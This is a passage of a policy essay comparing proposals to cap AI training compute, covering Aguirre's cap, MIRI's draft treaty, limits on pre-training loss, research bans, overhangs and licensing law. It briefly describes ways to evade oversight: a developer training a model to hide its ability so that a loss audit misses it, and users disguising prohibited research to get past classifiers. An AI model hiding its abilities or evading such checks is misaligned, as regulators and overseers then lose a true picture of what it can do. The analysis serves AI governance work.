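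METR had more evidence at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on performance, training compute and staffing. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The technology writer Ben Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found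 most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

If METR is right, the extra progress is the kind that a compute cap fails to restrain. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration training compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved sixfold, for a combined 24-fold. Doubling the pace of progress would then take 24 × 24, or 576-fold, growth in effective compute a year. If compute still grows fourfold, methods must improve 144-fold, and an AI that now needs ten times the cap would fit under it in less than six months. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast as before, which is METR's lower figure, methods would improve about 21-fold a year and it would take nine months.

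Those numbers are a poor basis for planning because they hold only if the relationship between compute and test scores stays steady and the spurt continues. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, much of the acceleration may be a one-time jump. But even a short spurt would permanently reduce the margin between the cap and whatever it is meant to prevent.

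### Gains that appear only in large runs

Small experiments suggest much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small language models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better model design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years before an AI that needs ten times the cap could be trained within it.

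The runs were a hundred million times smaller than the cap allows, and Patel and Han expect large models to behave differently. A small model has little capacity and benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Much research on model design has gone into making large runs possible, by saving memory or keeping training stable on huge clusters, and a test with small models misses most of that value. Their result still raises a doubt about future gains. If better data has driven most of the progress in pre-training, that progress could slow once developers have filtered the existing internet as well as they can, unless synthetic data can take its place, which Patel and Han did not test.

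*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the difference came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

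This matters for a cap because developers have usually improved their methods and enlarged their runs at the same time. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the effects of these two changes get mixed up. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain at the 2025 level of compute.

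Under a hard cap, compute per run is constant, so the smaller gain applies. Davidson, who works at Forethought, thinks the correction is minor because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. The correction could be larger for a very low cap, because methods that developers chose for runs of 10^26 FLOP may lose some of their advantage at 10^24. A cap that low would then last longer than the formula predicts.

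### Whether a cap also slows research

Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. If a cap made experiments scarce, *g* would fall and the cap would last longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

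Labour includes research that AI does. If labour doubles while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, about 1.5. If both double, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. After allowing for those chips, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent. In this model, reducing research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35 per cent of its earlier rate, unless labour grew to compensate.

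Aguirre's cap would not reduce research compute in this way. It limits the compute that goes into each model, and the compute used for models that researchers discard on their own judgement doesn't count. A company could lawfully run ten thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP in a year and then use what it learned in one run at the cap.

A company under the cap might even run more experiments than before, because the chips it can't use for one giant run are available for research. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for a dozen runs at the cap.

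The cap would prevent only the largest experiments, in which developers learn how a method behaves at a size nobody has tried. How much that would slow developers is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes Anthropic's acceleration as evidence against the extreme view that more research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, or that many improvements depend on ever larger runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

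### Lowering the cap over time

With yearly efficiency gains of two- to sixfold, a fixed cap would hold back an AI that needs ten times the permitted compute for roughly one to four years. If the recent acceleration continues, the delay would be shorter. That might be enough time to build institutions or learn more about controlling AI, but it could not support a lasting ban. A cap could prevent such an AI for decades only if the AI needs an enormous amount of compute or governments keep tightening the limit.

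To keep the allowed effective compute constant, they would have to divide the cap by *g* every year.

| Years after the cap begins | Cap at threefold gains | Cap at sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

A regulator would need to know *g* to follow such a schedule, but most of the evidence is held by companies that want to hide it from competitors. They would have another reason to hide it if a high *g* meant a lower cap. If the regulator assumed threefold annual gains and the true figure was sixfold, the cap would be twice as loose as intended after one year and eight times as loose after three.

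A falling cap would also apply to many more organisations. After three years of sixfold annual gains from better training methods, the cap would be 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $3 million at the rental prices that Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, which a university or a small company could afford, so inspectors would have to watch far more clusters. The law would also forbid anyone to repeat Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than eight times as much compute and produced a model that is already free to download.

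Lowering the cap would do little about models that already exist. Under Aguirre's counting rules, a company could not lawfully fine-tune an old model whose original training exceeded the new cap. But people could still run it and connect it to better software, and if its weights were open, they could secretly fine-tune it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues' proposal would avoid some of these problems by starting from a much lower cap and restricting research into more efficient methods.

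### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposes limiting pre-training loss, which falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods. Unlike a compute cap, this limit doesn't require the regulator to estimate how fast pre-training is becoming more efficient. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Before exceeding a limit, developers might have to find a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

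The losses of different companies' models are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. One that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, and would seem to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a neutral third party could easily put together a suitable test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

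Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A developer could train a highly capable model to give zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. One such token in the test would then make the model's loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company might find a subtler one, or have an innocent reason to train its models on something other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether it was hiding any ability.

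Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but his objections to a limit on loss would apply even if everyone measured loss honestly. He argues that the limit would push companies toward heavier post-training, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Lorica (2026) highlights the second objection in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a model could then probably design still more capable AI despite the limit.

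A limit on loss would complement a cap on total compute by restricting gains from more efficient pre-training, while the cap would restrict the amount of reinforcement learning. Neither would stop a developer from finding a more efficient kind of reinforcement learning.

### Limiting the share of compute used for research

Another option is to slow the search for better methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes 51 per cent.

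Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code and data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. Capabilities work would include experiments, data generation, training runs and anything AI agents did to help with them, as well as research that improved both safety and capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures.

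In Greenblatt's model, cutting the share of compute used for research from 66 to 20 per cent slows software progress to about 58 per cent of its earlier pace if labour doesn't change. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because AI agents that do research would also have less compute. But the limit applies to a share of a growing total. A company that slightly more than tripled its chips could do as much research as before, so regulators would have to keep reducing the share or set an absolute limit.

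Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to get round it. A company might run experiments on chips rented elsewhere, or label capabilities work as safety research. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6 per cent.

Such auditing would require far more access than Aguirre wants, because auditors would have to know the purpose of each computation. Unlike a cap, the plan also sets no ceiling, so it would delay a dangerous AI but never forbid one. However, it would restrain the algorithmic progress that weakens a cap over time, so the two measures might work better together than alone.

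### What happens when a limit ends

All these limits create an overhang, but what it consists of depends on the limit. Under a fixed compute cap, developers can use better methods as soon as they find them, so the overhang is mainly chips. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a developer could increase it 64-fold as soon as a three-year cap ended.

A cap that falls to offset better methods leaves room for a much larger jump. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap would be 27 times lower after three years, and the possible jump would be 27 × 64, or about 1,700-fold. With sixfold gains, it would be almost 14,000-fold. A limit on loss mainly lets unused methods accumulate, and a thief or departing employee could pass these to a rival far more easily than a warehouse full of chips. If companies had moved chips from research to customers, they could move them back.

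OpenAI may be an example of a small overhang. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026 and then used spare compute for several larger runs. That would explain why its models' loss hardly moved for so long and then fell sharply within about six months. gw calls this the explanation to beat but does not claim it is certain.

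Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, although they accept that it would create a significant overhang. They argue that almost any way of slowing AI has the same drawback, and that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. If a limit delayed a dangerous AI by three years and developers caught up within six months of its end, people would have less time to react to each new model during those six months, but they would have had three more years to prepare for all of them. Governments could also lift the limit in stages, or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pre-training methods, because fewer unused improvements would accumulate.

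The argument for delay is persuasive if people use the time well and governments decide when the delay ends. But one country or company could also end it by breaking the limit. Under a fixed compute cap, the reward for doing so would grow every year, and after three years the first to break it could train a model with 64 times as much compute as anyone who still complied.

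## A draft treaty with a cap a thousand times lower

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's. At the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, this cap would last about four to six years longer than his. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, so that the cap would not become ineffective a few years later. It therefore tries to address the two weakest premises behind Aguirre's cap, which are that autonomous general AI needs more compute than the cap allows and that it will continue to.

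Scher and colleagues want to halt progress earlier than Aguirre does, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They fear such a system could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The halt might have to last decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
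| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for a model that existed before the treaty | Further training forbidden |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | All training forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe, given the methods of 2025. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, and they wanted that gap in case methods improved. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

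The buffer has probably gone already. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would be as effective as a run of 4 × 10^24 to 11 × 10^24 FLOP was in August 2025. That is at least as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3. To restore the original buffer, governments would now have to set the cap at roughly 1–2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The limit for older models exists because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it can forbid heavy retraining. 10^23 FLOP would let a developer train DeepSeek-V3 on another 450 billion tokens, assuming six operations per active weight per token. That is about 3 per cent of its original training data, which is plenty to keep the model up to date but probably too little to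 make it much better at reasoning. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If their rounded figures are close, R1 took several times 10^23 FLOP of training beyond V3's.

The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. That many chips would reach the lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lowest threshold by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. But at the rental prices Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $7,000, so many university projects would need permission under an international treaty.

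### Approved methods, exemptions and emergency changes

To get that permission, a developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the treaty's technical agency. One American and one Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, would have to approve the run in writing. Once training began, the agency could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if they showed worrying abilities. A Chinese inspector could block an American university's project, or an American inspector a Chinese one's, and the draft contains little to stop either country from using this power to hold back the other's industry.

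Training above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the agency's approved list. A new method would be forbidden until approved, which puts the burden on the developer. Unlike Aguirre's rules, the draft applies its limits to each training run separately. A company could therefore stay under the cap by spending 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a new model that learns from the outputs of a far stronger one built before the treaty. The list covers ways of generating data as well as network designs and training algorithms, so inspectors could prevent this by leaving distillation from strong models off it.

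The agency could also grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. An exempt project might even exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Many specialised systems would not need an exemption, and AlphaFold, at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by Aguirre's estimate, would not even need approval. The difficult cases are large language models trained for medicine or science, which may also be good at much else. The agency would have to predict these models' abilities in advance, and Scher and colleagues fell back on compute because such predictions are difficult.

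If delay would create a security risk, the director could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the rules. It also makes the rules hard to tighten, because either country could keep an emergency cut from lasting more than thirty days. If the cap had to fall by a factor of three to six every year, the two governments would have to agree repeatedly.

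### The case for restricting research

The draft avoids most of those cuts if it can stop methods from improving. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into decentralised training that could escape inspectors, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would classify restricted work as prohibited or controlled. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

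Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but think they are necessary here because steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. They are unsure whether governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed for language models about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump might come without warning. Someone might also develop a kind of AI that needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects.

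A low cap on compute would still allow much of this research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute that went into developing each of 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Barnett is one of the draft's four authors, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers could go on improving models even if the world's supply of compute suddenly froze, because some advances work at any scale.

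Other gains appear only in large runs, such as the transformer's growing advantage over older networks. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and under the draft researchers could not test them above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^22 without approval. So the cap would slow some of the most valuable research even without a ban. The ban matters most for the many smaller improvements that a few people can find with a few chips, which are also the hardest for inspectors to detect.

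### The cost to free inquiry

A discovery often has both permitted and prohibited uses. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a cancer-detection model may also halve it for a general-purpose model. The draft leaves the agency to decide which research is prohibited and to revise that decision as circumstances change, so a scientist could start a lawful project and find it prohibited a year later. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

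American law offers two precedents, neither very reassuring. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Until 1996 the government used arms-export rules to restrict the spread of cryptography. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear rule violates the constitutional protection of speech, because the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. That case concerned a magazine's plan to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Few people have ever needed to study bomb design, whereas machine learning is a standard subject with many ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

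The agency could do less damage by concentrating on the 5,000 and leaving teaching and older published work alone. It would still be banning ideas because of what others might build with them. That is a serious drawback even to people who accept that the danger is real, and it is hard to justify unless the ban slows progress.

### Whether inspectors could find prohibited research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a research ban. Some are familiar, such as interviews, search warrants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. A model for the rewards is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Among the newer measures, an AI could review all of a company's code and report only that a file contains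 a novel training algorithm, without showing trade secrets to a foreign inspector.

One of the most useful measures, which relies on the compute cap, is for inspectors to review the code for every substantial training run. People who secretly discover a better method usually need a large cluster to benefit from it, and the treaty would place almost all large clusters under monitoring. If inspectors found an unpublished method in the code, they would know that someone had broken the rules. The check would miss methods used in a secret data centre, but it would stop a small hidden team from using the world's biggest computers.

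Scher expects a ban to cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because companies and researchers obey the law and investors avoid legal risk. He calls the figure speculative. A tenfold gain in efficiency now takes 1.3 to 2.1 years. If his figure is right and progress slows in proportion, the same gain would take 13 to 21 years at 10 per cent of the current pace, and a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could last for decades.

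That estimate fits companies and universities better than governments. A state that wanted a secret programme could pay its scientists well and protect them from prosecution. Scher judges a cluster of eight H100s small enough to be "effectively undetectable", and he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem of all. Even open facilities pose difficulties because, as Scher (2025) acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

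Scher warns that governments could also abuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. This risk is high for monitoring software on researchers' computers and low for whistleblower rewards. A treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and code review at large clusters would probably achieve most of the slowdown in commercial research with much less intrusion. It would be less likely to catch a determined state than a company, but that is also true of the harsher measures.

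### Models that already exist

The draft restricts new models but lets companies run existing ones on monitored chips, with no general limit on speed. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI and hope that access to it will give countries a reason to join. They also think inspectors can tell training from inference fairly easily by how much data the chips exchange. It is much harder to check what a running model is working on.

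They warn that governments must control inference as well as training if anyone has already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could do a substantial part of AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer.

By late 2026 that judgement is out of date. The evidence on catastrophic harm is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra did well in AISI's test, but breaking into one simulated network is far short of a catastrophe. The evidence on AI research is stronger, since METR and, to a lesser extent, Tadepalli credit AI with part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The weaknesses Epoch AI found mean the models have not replaced human researchers. But the warning is about AI that speeds up the search for more efficient algorithms, and models may be able to do that just by assisting good researchers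 around the clock.

So the draft's exception for existing models is probably no longer safe. If the United States and China signed the draft as it stands, companies would have to stop training large models, and they could use the freed chips to run more copies of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Using those copies for prohibited research would be illegal, but enforcing the ban would require detecting violations. Secret projects would gain the most, because until now they have needed both chips and rare human experts. Scher points out that once AI can do the research, they need only chips.

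Scher describes two remedies. Automated classifiers could read every prompt and output for signs of prohibited research, as AI companies already do for other misuse. Or chips could run only models on an approved list, which might exclude the strongest models of 2026. Users could disguise their work to get past a classifier, and locks like the one proposed for chips have a poor record of protecting music and films. Both remedies require far more access than Aguirre's plan, which would give regulators only a count of operations. Neither would help with published weights running on unmonitored chips. Governments could still restrict access to models whose weights remain secret, which appear to include the strongest, but they would have to protect those weights from foreign spies.

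### Other proposed limits

The figure of 10^24 FLOP is older than MIRI's draft. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global cap on training compute and an international consortium to oversee advanced AI. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. That treaty is stricter than MIRI's about existing models. It would forbid anyone to possess or use a system above the cap, so GPT-4, which took about twenty times as much compute, would have been banned. It is more lenient about research. It acknowledges that better algorithms will make the cap too loose and relies on a yearly conference to review the limit. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer that trained with 16-bit numbers could argue that none of its compute counted.

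| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Oversight begins at | Existing models | Research into better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Use forbidden above the cap | No general ban; yearly review of the cap |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Up to 10^20 FLOP/s | No general ban; agency may lower the cap |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No general limit on speed | Restricted |

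Others start from the time they want to gain or the risk they would accept. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while scientists learn how to keep powerful AI under human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would allow more general AI if its developer could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. This rule would limit the danger itself and would not need changing whenever methods improved. But nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what an AI model can do, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from long experience with its parts.

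The most recent plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by forbidding rapid bursts of progress from AI-driven research. The plan would make frontier research public instead of banning it. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, data centres that train leading models would have to publish their model designs and training methods, while those serving customers could keep their work private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and each country could see what the other was doing.

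Openness would restrict science much less than MIRI's ban, and it would make a slowdown easier to check. But it works poorly with a fixed cap, because every published improvement would let all developers, including small groups and governments outside the deal, build stronger models with the same compute. It works better in a plan like this one, which accepts gradual progress and tries to control its speed.

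### Choosing between 10^24 and 10^27

The draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as its precedent for a numerical cap. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Scher and colleagues credit it with at least somewhat hindering the development of larger warheads. A numerical cap also avoids disputes about definitions. But kilotons measure explosive power directly, so the test limit could stay at 150. The models that can be trained with 10^24 FLOP get better every year unless research stops, so a compute cap needs either regular cuts or a research ban.

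A cap of 10^24 would make it illegal to repeat the training of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3, or to train a successor to the models of 2026. People could keep using existing models, so they would mainly lose future improvements. If the halt succeeded, AI might remain as unreliable at professional work as it is today for decades, and any medical discoveries or economic growth that better general models could bring would be delayed. Narrow systems would make up for part of this loss, but nobody knows how much.

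A cap of 10^27 imposes very little burden now, because it may not forbid any model trained so far. For the same reason, it allows AI that can attack networks and speed up AI research. Preventing the training of more such models requires a cap well below 10^26. Even 10^25 might not be low enough, because Anthropic has disclosed only an upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to set the cap low. Governments can raise a cap that proves too strict, with the loss of some years of progress, but if the cap is too loose, a developer may train a model that nobody can recall. But strict caps are much harder to enforce. At 40 per cent utilisation, exceeding 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, while exceeding 10^24 would take only about 80. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 80,000 H100s would be easy to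 find, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

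## Licences for large training runs

The fourth premise in the case for caps is that licensing rules and chip controls can stop anyone from exceeding the caps. The rules have to come first, because a chip can enforce a limit only after someone with legal authority has set it. Neither the United States nor the European Union has yet given a regulator the power to refuse a training run because of its size.

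### Reports, licences and bans

A licensing rule makes the developer wait for permission, which a reporting threshold does not require and a ban does not offer. The regulator may refuse permission, grant it with conditions or later withdraw it.

The difference between reporting rules, licences and bans matters most when a regulator is short of staff. Training can continue while reports wait to be read, so a dangerous run may finish before any official reads about it. A backlog of licence applications delays every applicant, and developers with idle chips will complain to politicians. A ban creates no backlog, though someone still has to look for violations.

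Aguirre's scheme combines reports above 10^25 FLOP, licences that depend on what a system can do, and a ban above 10^27 FLOP.

### One developer under Aguirre's scheme

Suppose a company plans to train a general model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and expects it to match experts in most fields and work alone for days. The company registers the run in a national database. Because the model would be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, a national authority must also approve a safety and security plan before training starts.

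At that point the company can calculate the model's compute but can only guess at its abilities. If it predicts that the model will be strong in only two of the three properties, it has to register but needs no approved plan. A company might underestimate the abilities by mistake or on purpose, and the authority would find out only once the model existed. A regulator could address this by presuming that every run above, say, 10^26 FLOP belongs in the higher tier unless the developer shows otherwise.

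After training, the company must get a safety case approved before it can release the model. In it, the company must guarantee that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and must address security against hackers, human control, a kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse. Aguirre wants reviewers to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can, and he would not exempt open-weight models. Since anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safety training, few open models this capable could pass.

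Nobody can yet put a trustworthy upper limit on the risk from a large general model, so an authority that took the standard literally would have to refuse every application in this tier. The licence requirement would then, in effect, ban autonomous general AI at any level of compute, which the cap does not do. Companies would press hard for a looser standard, and much of the scheme's value would depend on whether the authority gave in.

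A year later the company wants to train a successor with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The authority doesn't need to read its safety plan, because the run exceeds the cap and only an international agreement could lift the prohibition.

### What a refusal would rest on

Aguirre thinks a new agency would probably issue the licences, relying on developers' safety cases and independent audits. He would introduce the first reporting and oversight rules through new legislation or existing powers, such as an executive order.

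The US government is unlikely to have the power to refuse a licence for a training run under existing law. Courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, according to an article in Just Security, an online law journal. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on large training runs. The power to require reports is much narrower than the power to forbid training, so a binding cap would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

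With such an act in place, a cap would be easier to defend in court than a judgement about safety. A company whose safety case failed could argue for years, with its own experts, about whether the agency had weighed the evidence reasonably. If the agency instead refused a licence because a run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, the company could dispute little except the count, although the gaps in the counting rules would give it some grounds to do so.

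The cap would also have to fall as training methods improved. If Congress wrote the cap into the statute, every cut would need another vote. If Congress let the agency set it, the agency would normally have to publish each proposed cut, consider public comments and then defend the final rule against lawsuits. The agency would have to do this about once a year to keep up with three- to sixfold yearly gains in efficiency.

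Constitutional protection of speech may also restrict licensing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way. A limit on training is probably easier to defend than a limit on publishing weights, because it restricts the use of computers before there are any weights to publish.

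### Existing laws that use compute

The best-known rules with compute thresholds all impose duties and leave developers free to train models of any size.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 FLOP | Notify the government, report how the weights are protected, share the results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
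| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report serious incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |

The American order also required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s to report them. Aguirre would set the same rate as the limit for running an AI system.

A model above the European threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but it would do so because of the model's risks, regardless of the model's size. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI and controls what companies deploy in Europe rather than what they build elsewhere. Both gaps would matter a great deal if the aim were to reassure a rival government.

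California adopted SB 53 after a fight over an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan had shifted toward transparency by having developers publish their own plans for assessing and reducing risk. Publishing a weak plan may embarrass a developer, but it doesn't prevent the developer from training the model.

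The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would not have limited training within the United States, and the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect.

### Whether compute should decide anything

Heim and Koessler think thresholds like these are the right way to use compute. They argue that a regulator should base only light, provisional requirements on a crude measure of risk, and should save burdensome or final decisions for more accurate measures. A developer that crosses a compute threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safety measures it needed. A hard cap does the opposite, because it imposes a final prohibition on the basis of compute, which they call a very crude proxy for risk.

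They point to other fields that use a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. American environmental regulators assess a contaminant's risk thoroughly only if its concentration exceeds a set level. In the European Union, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks it creates, but it may keep growing.

A defender of caps can accept all this and reply that the second stage doesn't work well enough yet. Most safety tests take place after training, when thieves can already steal the model and its developer has a large investment to recover. Tests can also badly underestimate a model's abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests with low token limits did. Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy and wants the cap only as a backstop to rules based on ability.

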